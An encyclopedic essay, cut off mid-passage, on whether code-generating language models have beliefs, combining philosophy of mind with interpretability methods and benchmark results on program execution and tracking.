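# Whether code-generating neural models have beliefs

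## Code-generating models and the question of belief

A code model is a neural network, usually a large language model, that generates computer programs. Given a description in ordinary words, it writes code in Python, Java or another language, and the code often works at the first attempt. When a person writes a program, observers explain what she does by her beliefs, such as that the file holds dates, that the loop stops at the last line, or that her colleague wants a chart. Whether a similar explanation applies to a code model is an open question. Research on it draws on methods from machine learning for looking inside the network and on accounts of belief from philosophy of mind, several of which are incompatible.

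Programs are unusually well suited to studying whether models have beliefs because the rules of a programming language fix what each instruction does. Anyone who claims that a model represents some fact about a program can run the program to check that fact, which is rarely possible with ordinary prose about the world.

### Three lines of Python

```
xs = [3, 1, 2]
ys = xs.sort()
print(ys[0])
```

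The program crashes on line 3, although it looks as if it puts a sorted copy of the list xs into ys and prints the first element, which would be the smallest number. Dalke and Hettinger explain in *Sorting Techniques*, a page of Python's official documentation, that sort() reorders the list in place and returns None, Python's value for the absence of a value. After line 2, xs is [1, 2, 3] and ys is None, which has no first element to print. Changing line 2 to ys = sorted(xs), which builds a new list, would have worked, as would changing line 3 to print(min(xs)).

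People make this mistake too. A correspondent on the Python developers' mailing list once asked for an option to make sort() return the list, while granting that this could lead people to believe they had a sorted copy. Van Rossum (2002), Python's creator, replied in *Sort() returning sorted list* that this is exactly why sort() doesn't return the list. In *suggestion about the sort() function of the list instance*, qhlonline (2017) wanted to chain another call onto sort(). Someone answered with a passage from Python's Programming FAQ about programmers who write y.sort() expecting a sorted copy of y.

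In both exchanges, the natural explanation of the bug is a false belief about sort(). If a code model writes the same second line, a false belief could again explain it, but so could the model's training text, which contains many similar lines, some of them wrong.

### How a code model works

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The line ys = xs.sort() might come to half a dozen of them. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe it, the model's basic operation is to compute a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far:

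P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Software then picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, building the program one token at a time.

The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the vector with information from other tokens. It does this through a mechanism called attention, which combines information from the other tokens' vectors and gives more weight to the more relevant ones. In models that write from left to right, a token's vector can draw only on earlier tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation. After several layers, the vector for ys on line 3 may contain information from line 2, where ys got its value, but whether it does has to be tested empirically.

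How each layer changes the vectors depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them. The weights stay the same in ordinary use, but the model computes new hidden states for each text.

Training begins with pretraining, in which an optimisation algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in an enormous body of text. The text need not contain much code. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) used models of up to 137 billion parameters and a corpus of 2.81 trillion tokens. Of these, 18.7 billion, less than one per cent, came from web pages that mixed code with prose, such as tutorials and question-and-answer sites. They did not set out to include source files. Other developers, including those of the early code model Codex,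 trained their models further on large collections of open-source code.

Pretraining yields a model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on example answers and on answers that people have ranked. For code, they can also use test results, which are a more exact signal. Austin and colleagues used tests to evaluate generated programs. Every problem in their main test set came with three test cases, and a program counted as correct if it passed all three. Developers now also use tests in training. The model writes many attempts at a problem, each attempt is run, and the optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights to make the attempts that passed more likely. Next-token prediction trains the model to reproduce whatever people tend to write, including common bugs, whereas training on test results reinforces programs that pass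 the tests, even if they contain errors the tests miss.

Many code models now also work as agents. Software runs the program the model has written and feeds the result back as further tokens, which the model can use in its next attempt. With the three lines above, the model would receive a Python error message that a value of type NoneType does not support indexing. If it then replaces xs.sort() with sorted(xs), the repair is poor evidence that it represented the fault beforehand, because the error message nearly describes the fault. An experimenter who wants to know what the model represented has to examine it before it receives the message.

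A model trained to predict tokens does not necessarily do only that. Millière and Buckner call the opposite assumption the redescription fallacy. It ignores the later stages of training and mistakes the training objective for a full account of what the system does. But nothing in the architecture or the training guarantees that a model represents the value of ys, and only a study of the trained model can show whether it does.

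### Belief, proposition, credence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines belief, roughly, as the attitude people have when they take something to be the case. This definition doesn't require reflection or conviction. Most adults, for example, believe that they have heads but seldom think about it.

People believe propositions, which are things that can be true or false. Different sentences can express the same proposition, as "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" do. When the interpreter reaches line 3, the Python test `ys is None` arguably expresses the same proposition as the English sentence "ys is None on line 3". Belief is one of several propositional attitudes, or stances towards a proposition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sorts these into belief-like and desire-like attitudes by their direction of fit. A belief that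 does not match the world is at fault, while a desire that does not match it is only unsatisfied.

The distinction matters in practice for a code model. A model might represent the proposition that the program prints 1 as what the program will do, which would be a false belief, or as what the program ought to do, which would be closer to a goal. It might also merely suppose the proposition while working out what would follow if sort() did return a list. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues on these grounds that explaining a system requires knowing how its active concepts combine into a proposition and which attitude the system takes to it, not just which concepts are active.

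Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, from 0 for certainty that a proposition is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. Philosophers disagree about whether plain belief is just a high credence or a separate state. A language model produces probabilities at every step, but these attach to tokens, so they can't be read directly as credences. If a programmer has typed the comment "# ys is", the probability of None as the next token depends on how people write comments as well as on what ys contains. A model could give None a low probability because few people would bother to note it. Keeling and Street, as Millière and Buckner report, call the step from token probabilities to credences in propositions a bridging problem and regard it as intractable.

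The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes standing beliefs, which a person has even when she isn't thinking about them, from occurrent ones, which are active at the moment. Chalmers prefers to call the active state a judgement, and he extends the distinction to neural networks, where a standing belief would be in the weights and an active judgement in the hidden states. This mapping is a useful guide to where to look, but it is rough. For instance, a page of documentation pasted into the prompt can inform everything the model writes in that session without changing any weights.

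Sincere assertion and behaviour can conflict. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses people who sincerely affirm that the races are intellectually equal yet often act and react as if they did not believe it. He holds that their judgement diverges from their standing belief, which is in an in-between condition. A code model could similarly answer, correctly, that sort() returns None and then write ys = xs.sort(). It would be hard to say either that such a model believes the fact about sort() or that it does not.

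### Four kinds of candidate belief

The three-line program offers four different things for a model to have beliefs about:

- the language: sort() returns None;
- the program's state: ys is None on line 3;
- correctness: this program fails;
- the situation: the user wants the smallest element.

The proposition about the language holds for every Python program and appears in the documentation. If a model believes it, this is a standing belief that the model acquired in training and stores in its weights.

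The model cannot have acquired the proposition about the program's state in the same way, unless this program occurred in the training text. A program state is the values of all variables at one point in a program's execution, and for a new program the model has to work it out from the text it is given. Any belief of this kind would be an active judgement, and the hidden states for the tokens of line 3 are the obvious place to look for it. Experimenters can also check this kind of belief with the least effort and on the largest scale, by generating thousands of short programs, running them, and recording what each variable held.

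A program can fail by crashing or by not doing what somebody wanted. This program crashes, which anyone can verify by running it. If the second line had been ys = xs, the program would run and print 3, and whether that counted as failure would depend on what the program was meant to do. Judging correctness in this fuller sense therefore depends partly on judging the situation. Judgements about correctness are also hard to identify inside a model. A model might classify the program as faulty because the pattern "= xs.sort()" appears in so many questions from puzzled beginners, without representing the value of ys at all.

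The formal advantage of programs does not extend to the situation. Running the code cannot establish that the user wants the smallest element, and nothing in the three lines indicates it. The user may want the code to crash, for example to prepare a lesson on common mistakes. Evidence about what a model represents here has to come from the surrounding conversation, and a researcher cannot check that evidence by running the code.

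A model could have some of these beliefs and lack others, so evidence for one kind does not carry over to the rest.

### Instruments for looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's hidden states. To probe for whether ys is None, they would run the model on many programs, collect the hidden state at a chosen token in each, label each state by whether ys was None, and train the classifier on those pairs. If the classifier does well on programs it has not seen, the hidden states contain information about the property, but that alone does not show that the model uses the information.

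A sparse autoencoder is a two-layer network that learns to reproduce a hidden state while keeping almost all the units in its middle layer at zero. Researchers then examine what makes each unit active, so they don't need a list of properties in advance. Chalmers describes how Templeton and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with around a hundred active at a time. Just under half seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting. Most of the interpretable units seem to correspond to concepts, but at least one looks more like the proposition that a piece of code is unsafe.

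In an intervention, researchers change a model's hidden states while it runs and observe how its output changes. Suppose they shift the hidden state for ys from values typical of None to values typical of a list. If the model then predicts a number instead of an error, that is evidence that it was using the information about ys in that hidden state. Steering is an intervention that pushes the output in a chosen direction. For example, when Templeton and colleagues amplified a unit that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude kept talking about the bridge.

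### Three questions

A model's skill at writing programs may not show that it represents what programs do. A representation here is an internal state that stands for something, that the system uses as standing for it, and that can be wrong about it. In 2021, the largest of Austin and colleagues' models solved 59.6 per cent of their basic Python problems, but even their best models were generally unable to predict what a program would output for a given input. Those models were far weaker than today's, but they show that a model can be able to write code without being able to work out what code does.

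Whether such representations, if a model has them, can be beliefs in propositions depends partly on what beliefs are. Representationalists hold that beliefs are internal representations with a certain role. On a dispositional view, they are patterns of disposition that many kinds of mechanism could underlie. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the older literature generally attributed beliefs to thermostats and chess computers only on a strongly dispositional view, but more theories might have to count a large language model as a believer. Chalmers suggests a way to make progress without settling whether machines have minds. He asks which generalised propositional attitudes a system has and what they explain, and he allows that even a thermostat may have some.

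Researchers can read every weight and hidden state of a model they have access to, but these numbers don't directly show what a state represents. Suppose a probe separates programs in which ys is None from those in which it is a list. The state it has found might represent that ys is None, that ys is not a list, or that indexing ys will fail. All three interpretations fit these programs, so researchers would need other cases to distinguish them. If ys is the number 5, it is not None, but it is also not a list and can't be indexed. If ys is a tuple, it is neither None nor a list, but it can be indexed.

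## What skill at writing programs shows

The usual case for thinking that code models represent what programs do starts from how well they write them. In numbered steps, this argument from competence is:

1. Code models write correct programs for specifications that did not occur in their training data.
2. Writing such programs requires tracking what the program does.
3. The best explanation of that tracking is that the model has internal states which represent what the program does.
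4. Therefore, code models represent what programs do.

Coding skill alone doesn't show that models have representations, and getting from representations to beliefs would need a further argument. Models do write programs that are new, at least as wholes. It is more doubtful that this requires tracking, because "tracking" covers two abilities that can occur separately. The step from tracking to representation also leaves open what exactly the model represents.

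### Programs that were not in the training data

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of coding skill. It consists of 500 problems from real open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of the problem, and its change to the code counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4 per cent of these had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. By then models were evidently solving most of the benchmark, and some of their solutions that were marked wrong were probably correct. But OpenAI also found that the training data of frontier models had included some of the problems, and it concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

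Researchers call this overlap between training data and test data "contamination". It is hard to avoid with public projects because the accepted solution is public too. A model could score well by reproducing that solution.

Memorisation can inflate a model's scores, but it can also make a model fail. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) examines 52 cases in which a small change to the wording of a programming problem turned a wrong answer from Qwen-7B, a small language model, into a right one. The paper attributes 14 of them to a renamed variable, such as s becoming seq, which kept the model from retrieving a wrong solution it had memorised. This is a judgement about causes made without looking inside the model.

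Contamination weakens benchmark scores as evidence but doesn't refute the claim about unseen specifications. Anyone can test that claim by making up a rule for renaming their own files and asking a model for a program that applies it. But a request can be new as a whole while all its parts are familiar. Perhaps nobody has written a program that sorts a particular set of invoices by date, drops the duplicates and saves the rest as a spreadsheet, but the training data will contain each of those steps many times. A model might satisfy the request by joining pieces that usually go together, and this may not involve tracking anything.

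### Writing code and following it

If writing programs required tracking what they do, one would expect models that write better to be better at predicting what programs do. Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, tested prediction directly. They had a language model generate Python functions and inputs, ran them to obtain the outputs, and kept 800 functions of 3 to 13 lines that a good programmer should be able to work out in a minute or so. This is one of them:

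```
def f(string):
    string_x = string.rstrip("a")
    string = string_x.rstrip("e")
    return string
```

The rstrip method removes every copy of a given letter from the right-hand end of a string. One program calls it twice on "xxxxaaee", first to remove a's and then to remove e's. The first call removes nothing, since the string ends in e, and the second removes the two e's, which leaves "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", which would be correct if the calls came in the opposite order.

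On CRUXEval, GPT-4 predicted 63 per cent of the outputs correctly, and 81 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning first. Those scores are out of date, but one comparison from the same study is still relevant. WizardCoder is a version of the model Code Llama 34B with further training on data from GPT models. That training raised its score on HumanEval, a test of writing short functions from descriptions, from 53.7 to 73.2 per cent, but did not significantly improve its ability to follow code, as measured by CRUXEval.

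A model can also get better at predicting what programs output without getting better at writing them. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, cite results for Meta's Code World Model, which was trained partly on execution traces, the sequences of states that programs pass through as they run. In an 8-billion-parameter version, adding the traces raised CRUXEval output prediction from 44.6 to 73.9 per cent, while the score for writing code, on SWE-bench Verified, went from 18.6 to 18.4. The two scores come from different stages of training, so they aren't perfectly comparable. The two skills are still related, since Gu and colleagues found that they tended to rise together in models without WizardCoder's kind of extra training.

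Current models score almost perfectly on the original test. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) reports 99.12 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 99.10 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro on 684 of the functions. But CRUXEval has been public since January 2024, so contamination is again a worry. Spiess and colleagues therefore kept the functions and gave each ten new inputs. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.36 per cent on these, but GPT-5.2 fell to 79.61 per cent, and it was right on every input for only 56 per cent of the functions. Familiarity with the published examples is a natural explanation for the fall, but it may not be the whole explanation, because the researchers used each model's default settings, which may have allowed different amounts of reasoning before the answer. The score of GPT-5 Nano, a smaller OpenAI model, hardly fell.

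Spiess and colleagues also collected inputs that make the functions crash. GPT-5.2 identified the right error in 14.77 per cent of these cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 48.56 per cent and GPT-5 Nano in 71.95 per cent. The prompt asked for an output value, and the researchers suspect that models sometimes respond by inventing a plausible one. A model asked what the program with ys = xs.sort() prints could make the same mistake.

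A model might also reach a correct output by a shortcut. To check for this, *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on values in the middle of a run, such as what a certain line assigns on the second pass through a loop. The benchmark has 60 problems, 255 programs that solve them in different ways, and 243 questions about intermediate states. With a direct prompt, GPT-5 correctly predicted every output of every version of the program for 84.62 per cent of the problems, but it answered only 18.96 per cent of the intermediate questions correctly. Gao and colleagues call this superficial execution.

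That reading is probably too strong for GPT-5. Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 62.40 and 67.95 per cent on the intermediate questions with the same prompt, although both were much worse than GPT-5 at predicting outputs. GPT-5 reached 64.93 per cent when prompted to reason step by step. Its low score may have come more from how it answered under the direct prompt than from how it arrived at its outputs. Oddly, the strict output scores correspond to fractions of 91, not of the stated 60 problems.

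The newest figures come from Chen and colleagues, who built 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to programming contests. For each case, they asked models for the program's final output on an input that produces a short run and on one that produces a longer run, and for the values of certain variables during and just after a loop. The models had no tools and could not run the code. The table gives the percentage of completed answers that were correct, with reasoning set to high or off (for GPT-5.6 Sol, "off" means the provider's minimal setting).

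| Model and reasoning setting | Output, short run | Output, longer run | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

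Models score far higher when they reason before answering. A model that reasons can write down the variables' values as it goes, as a person would with pencil and paper, so that some of the tracking happens in the text. The rows with reasoning off are a better guide to what a model can work out in its hidden states alone, and in those rows two of the three models score close to zero on intermediate values. Chen and colleagues caution that their comparisons do not isolate the length of the run or any internal mechanism for tracking state. For example, the questions about variables also involve modified code and a structured answer, either of which could cause errors.

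It is also unclear how much predicting a program's exact values has to do with writing programs. One program in the benchmark reads a string of 0s and 1s and keeps a running count of the substrings that meet a certain condition. For a string of 1,002 characters, the model has to give the count just before the 502nd pass through the loop, which is 63,250. A programmer who wrote this loop could explain what it counts and why it works, but she would not know that number until she computed it.

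"Tracking" can mean computing the exact program state for a given input, or being guided by what the code does in general, for instance that after `ys = sorted(xs)` the variable `ys` holds a sorted copy whatever `xs` contained. Writing programs doesn't require exact tracking, since people manage without it. It more plausibly requires the general kind, but predicting outputs is a poor test of that. A better test uses code that looks as if it does one thing but does another.

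### When appearance and behaviour come apart

Python allows a program to reassign the names of its built-in functions. After the line

```
len, print = print, len
```

the name print refers to the function that measures length, and len refers to the one that prints. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, took 1,000 functions from public repositories and put a swap of this kind before each. They then compared the probability that a model gave to the original body of the function, which was now wrong, with the probability it gave to a body that respected the swap. Every model they tested gave the wrong body the higher probability every time. In some families, including GPT-3, the larger models favoured it more strongly.

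This result is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because real Python files almost never begin with such a line, and token probabilities depend on what people tend to write as well as on what is correct. That explanation does not apply to the chat models, which the researchers asked to choose the correct program from the two. Anthropic's models of the time chose correctly in 10 to 18 per cent of cases and OpenAI's in fewer than 4 per cent.

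All these models are long out of date, but *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the swap test as very challenging. It reports that training on a game about differences in program behaviour improved GPT-4o-mini's score on the test, but the improvement did not carry over reliably to GPT-4.1-nano.

Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, used gentler changes. They took a correct solution to a problem and altered it without altering what it does. One alteration reverses a condition and exchanges the two branches, so that "if x == y do A, otherwise do B" becomes "if x != y do B, otherwise do A". Others rename variables or reorder statements that don't depend on each other. The researchers then cut the original and the altered program at the same point, had a model complete both,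 and ran the tests. For each pair they computed

effect = |A(altered) − A(original)|

where A is 1 if the completed program passes its tests and 0 if it does not. The average over all pairs would be 0 for a model whose success never depended on such changes.

Hooda and colleagues found average effects as high as 34 per cent in the ten models they studied, which included Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Reordering independent statements had the smallest effect. Some of the effect may come from borderline problems, because the measure counts changes from failure to success as well as the reverse, and leaves out problems on which the model failed both times. A smaller analysis of one model, StarCoder, is more revealing. In its training data, == occurs 3.9 times as often as !=. Replacing == with != lowered correctness by 13.21 per cent, while the opposite replacement lowered it by 7.37 per cent. Replacing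 > with the less common <= lowered it by 16.92 per cent, and the opposite replacement by 1.48 per cent. We would expect these differences if the model relied on familiar forms, but not if it tracked only the logic of the condition. However, the analysis covered only one model and three pairs of operators.

These models have also been superseded, but newer ones still have the weakness. When Spiess and colleagues replaced the variable names in CRUXEval's functions with common but irrelevant ones, GPT-5.2's score fell from 99.24 to about 76 per cent, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell only from 99.24 to 98.37. *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025) tested models on a harder task, working out the types of functions, and found that the most robust model, OpenAI's o3, kept about 64 per cent of its accuracy after a renaming that left the meaning intact. Gao and colleagues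 report that models generally do best on code written by models from their own family, even when other code does exactly the same thing.

Relying on names can be reasonable, because programmers choose them to tell other people what the code does. A reader expects a function called `average` to compute an average. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) treats names as useful evidence that can be wrong, and objects only when renaming changes a model's conclusion about something the code itself already settles. By that standard, GPT-5.2 does poorly in the CRUXEval experiment and Gemini 3 Pro does well.

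Gemini 3 Pro's results are hard to explain by familiarity with the surface of the code, so there is decent evidence that some current models can follow what short programs do when the names and inputs are unfamiliar. But these tests only involve reading programs. They show that a model has an ability it could use to write programs, but they don't show that it needs or uses that ability to do so.

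### Lookup tables and representations

Even if a code model tracks what its programs do, at least in the general sense, Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives the classic reason to doubt that intelligent-looking behaviour reveals anything about internal workings. Block imagines programmers who write down every sensible typed conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, their machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints its next line. The machine could keep up a conversation with anyone, but Block concludes that it would have no intelligence, because the programmers supplied everything clever in its replies.

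A coding version of the machine would store a correct program for every specification. Given the three-line example, it might print a repaired program that uses sorted(xs), but nothing inside it would represent the value of ys. It would also be a counterexample to the claim that writing correct programs requires tracking what they do.

Block's lookup table would be too large to build. If specifications are 100 tokens long and each token has only two sensible choices, a very conservative assumption, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, specifications. A model with a trillion weights would have to handle more than 10¹⁸ of them per weight. This doesn't undermine Block's argument that behaviour is not enough for intelligence, which requires only that the machine be possible in principle. But no actual code model can be such a table, and one that handles a wide range of new specifications must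 exploit what they have in common.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, builds a positive case on this. According to Yetman, an internal state R of a system represents a feature z if four conditions hold: R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, and R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Carrying information has its technical sense here:

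I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z) > 0

H(R) is the entropy of R, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and H(R | z) is the entropy that remains once z is known. The other conditions are needed because it is easy for something to carry information. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but a person who can only use it to soak up spilled milk isn't exploiting that information. Yetman offers the four conditions as jointly sufficient for representation and does not require that a representation could be wrong, so a state might meet them and still not be a representation in the stricter sense that belief seems to require.

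The case against calling these models lookup tables is that a lookup table returns only what someone has put into it. A multiplication table that goes up to 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. Yetman cites a network that learned to continue games of Othello from lists of moves. Researchers removed a quarter of the possible games from its training data, and it still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time in tests that included the removed games. In another experiment, a language model was given sixty pairs of colour codes and names, then had to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The correct name was among its three most likely answers 34 per cent of the time. The researchers then systematically rotated all the pairings, which made the individual pairs unfamiliar but preserved the relations between colours. The model scored 36 per cent with the rotated pairs and 13 per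 cent with randomly scrambled ones.

Neither experiment involves code, and a defender of lookup tables can appeal to approximate matching. A translation table might have no entry for "kitty", match it to "kitten" because the two share several pairs of letters, and return the French word for kitten. Yetman replies that such a system does represent features of its input, since it sorts new words by comparing them with stored features. This seems right, but it gives little support to the argument from competence, because the features are only pairs of letters. By the same reasoning, a code model that only matched the pattern "= xs.sort()" would represent the program's text but not the value of ys. The argument from competence requires representations of what programs do, and Yetman remains neutral about whether language models represent anything beyond features of text. Whether training on text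 could produce such representations at all is disputed, notably in discussions of a thought experiment about a model trained only on Java code.

Yetman also concedes that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system has representations. Suppose Maha has to drive from work to her children's school, a route she has never taken. If she gets there, she may have used a map, tried every road or kept turning right. If she doesn't, she may have had a good map but met roadworks. A blocked turn or a different city would defeat the right-turn rule, and renaming variables or swapping functions can similarly defeat a code model's shortcuts. Success under such changes can make a shortcut an implausible explanation, but finding a representation requires looking inside the model, as Jin and Rinard did with a model trained on small programs.

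### Knowing how and knowing that

A different objection to the argument is that skill may not need representations of facts. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that doing something intelligently means consulting truths about how to do it and then acting on them. People can consult truths well or badly, and if doing it well required consulting further truths, nobody could ever begin. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is different in kind from knowing that something is the case. Knowing how consists of dispositions to perform well in many circumstances and to adjust when they change, and these dispositions also distinguish a skill from a habit.

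On Ryle's account, a code model that writes good programs and copes with odd cases knows how to program, or has something very like that knowledge, but this doesn't show which propositions it represents. The tests with swapped names still matter on this account because they help distinguish skill from habit. The 2023 models that kept using len and print in the usual way after the swap seem to have been acting from habit.

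Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson reject Ryle's division in *Knowing How* (2001). They hold that a person knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and grasps this in the practical form that guides action. They answer the regress by denying that people must consult their knowledge before using it. Someone who knows that turning the knob will open the door shows this knowledge just by turning the knob. If they are right, a code model that knows how to program has propositional knowledge, which most philosophers take to include belief.

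The two philosophers also distinguish knowing how to do something from being able to do it, so competence alone does not establish belief. A pianist who loses her arms still knows how to play, they say, and ability without knowledge is possible too. A sceptic can therefore grant everything that code models can do and deny that they know how to do it. Even if a model does know how to program in this sense, it knows only that certain ways of writing code get certain results, for instance that calling sorted(xs) is a way to get a sorted copy. That is close to a belief about the language, but it falls well short of a judgement about a particular program, such as that ys is None on line 3.

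## Whether the meaning of programs can be learned from their text

The argument from competence works only if code models represent what programs do. Some researchers deny that training on text alone could give a model such representations, however much text it had. The best-known version of their objection includes a thought experiment about Java.

### A model trained on all the Java on GitHub

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguish form from meaning. Form is any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. For English, that something is the speaker's communicative intent, and understanding a sentence is working out the intent from the sentence. For the programming language Java they can be more exact. Running a program e turns inputs into outputs, so each e goes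 with a function i from inputs to outputs, and the meaning of Java is the set J of all such pairs:

J ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of Java programs, and I is the set of functions from inputs to outputs. A program that multiplies its input by two and one that adds its input to itself differ in form but have the same meaning.

Suppose someone trains a language model, of any kind and for any length of time, on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub. The model gets only the code, without a compiler, bytecode (the lower-level instructions that a compiler produces), or sample inputs or outputs. The developer then gives it a program and asks for the correct output.

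Bender and Koller call this test ridiculous and unfair, and say that is their point. A system that has learned what Java means can execute Java, but the training data contains no information about how to execute it. They conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, and that more data of the same kind would not help. They cite a similar argument by Harnad, that nobody could learn what Chinese words mean from a Chinese dictionary alone.

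Colleagues objected that the Java on GitHub includes unit tests, short pieces of code that check other code. A unit test might check that a sorting function returns [1, 2, 3] when given [3, 1, 2]. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from such input-output pairs, but only if its developer has equipped it to identify and interpret unit tests. They regard this as partial grounding (grounding is a link between language and what it is about), so such a learner would have more than form.

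This concession matters because tests are not the only place where programmers state what their code does. They also write comments, for instance that a function returns -1 if it can't find the item. A developer could strip out all the tests and comments, but the result would be unlike the training data of any actual code model. It is more useful to ask how much a model could learn from tests, and whether it needs special equipment to do so.

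### What assertions could teach

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned the part about tests into mathematics. An assertion is a statement in a program that two expressions have the same value, such as `assert 2 + 2 == 4`. Programmers usually write assertions that they expect to hold, so a large body of code is evidence about which expressions are equal. To find the most that such evidence could offer, Merrill and colleagues imagine a learner that can ask about any two expressions in any context and always gets the right answer. If ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of expression e in the surrounding text κ, the answer is

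ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise.

After a finite number of questions, the learner must produce a representation of each expression. A separate procedure then takes two of these representations and a context and decides, without further questions, whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. If its decisions are always correct, the learner has emulated the language.

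Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if every expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. A language containing only digits and the plus sign is an example, since 2+2 has the value 4 wherever it occurs as an expression. To represent expressions in any such language, a learner can list all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first. Here the list runs from 0 to 9, then +, then 00, 01 and so on. To represent 2+2, the learner goes down the list and checks whether each string has the same value as 2+2. The first match is 4, which is fifth on the list, so 2+2 is represented by the number 5. By the same method, 1+3 is also represented by 5, and 2+3 by 6. The search always ends, because the expression itself is somewhere on the list. Two expressions have the same value exactly when their numbers match.

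This is a limited kind of meaning, because the learner's labels capture only which expressions are equal. Its label for four is 5 only because of the order of the list.

Variables make a language non-transparent. In `x = 2; x + 6`, the expression x + 6 has the value 8, but after x = 3 it has the value 9, so no single label will do. That doesn't yet make emulation impossible, since the comparing procedure can look up the value of x in the context. To get an impossibility result, Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages in which the context leaves something out. Simplified slightly, half of the programs look like this:

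```
def leq():
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

The other half end with print(True). Each program has a particular number in place of n. M has the same value throughout a language and can be any whole number or infinity, but the programs don't specify it. The learner has to represent leq() and True so that the procedure can determine, for each n, whether they have the same value.

If M is infinite, leq() and True always have the same value. Suppose the learner asks about values of n up to 1,000, is told each time that the two are the same, and then stops, as it must at some point. It would have received the same answers if M were 1,001, and so would have produced the same representations. But when n is 1,001, leq() is True if M is infinite and False if M is 1,001, so the learner will be wrong about one of the two languages. The same problem arises wherever the learner stops, so no algorithm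 can emulate every language in the family.

Merrill and colleagues think this strengthens Bender and Koller's case, but it is hard to apply to real code models because the learner must identify one language among infinitely many without ever making a mistake. Merrill and colleagues point out that the difficulty disappears if M is known in advance. It also becomes manageable if n has an upper limit, because the learner can halve the range of possibilities with each question. For numbers up to a million, that takes about 20 questions.

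More importantly, the difficulty comes mainly from having only finitely many cases to learn from, rather than from learning from text. A human programmer who ran these programs and saw True printed for every n up to 1,000 still wouldn't know whether M was 1,001 or infinite. The positive result doesn't transfer easily either, since a model in pretraining can't ask questions and gets only the assertions that programmers happened to write.

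### An experiment with a language of logic

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested whether ordinary language models can learn in this way. They used a small language of propositional logic, with T for true, F for false, and symbols for "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). They trained two models of about 87 million parameters from scratch on 819.2 million equations between sentences with the same truth value, such as

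(T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F)

One model predicted each token from the ones before it, like GPT-2, and the other filled in gaps in a text, like RoBERTa. No equation had T or F alone on one side, so the data never directly gave a sentence's truth value.

The researchers then trained a probe to tell from the hidden states whether two new sentences had the same value. On the left-to-right model, the probe was right 98.8 per cent of the time. On an untrained copy it scored 49.9 per cent, which is what guessing would give, so the probe had not just learned the logic itself. On the gap-filling model it scored only 50.1 per cent, or 63.8 per cent with a more elaborate probe. But both models did well when Wu and colleagues had them complete equations without a probe (97.0 and 95.4 per cent).

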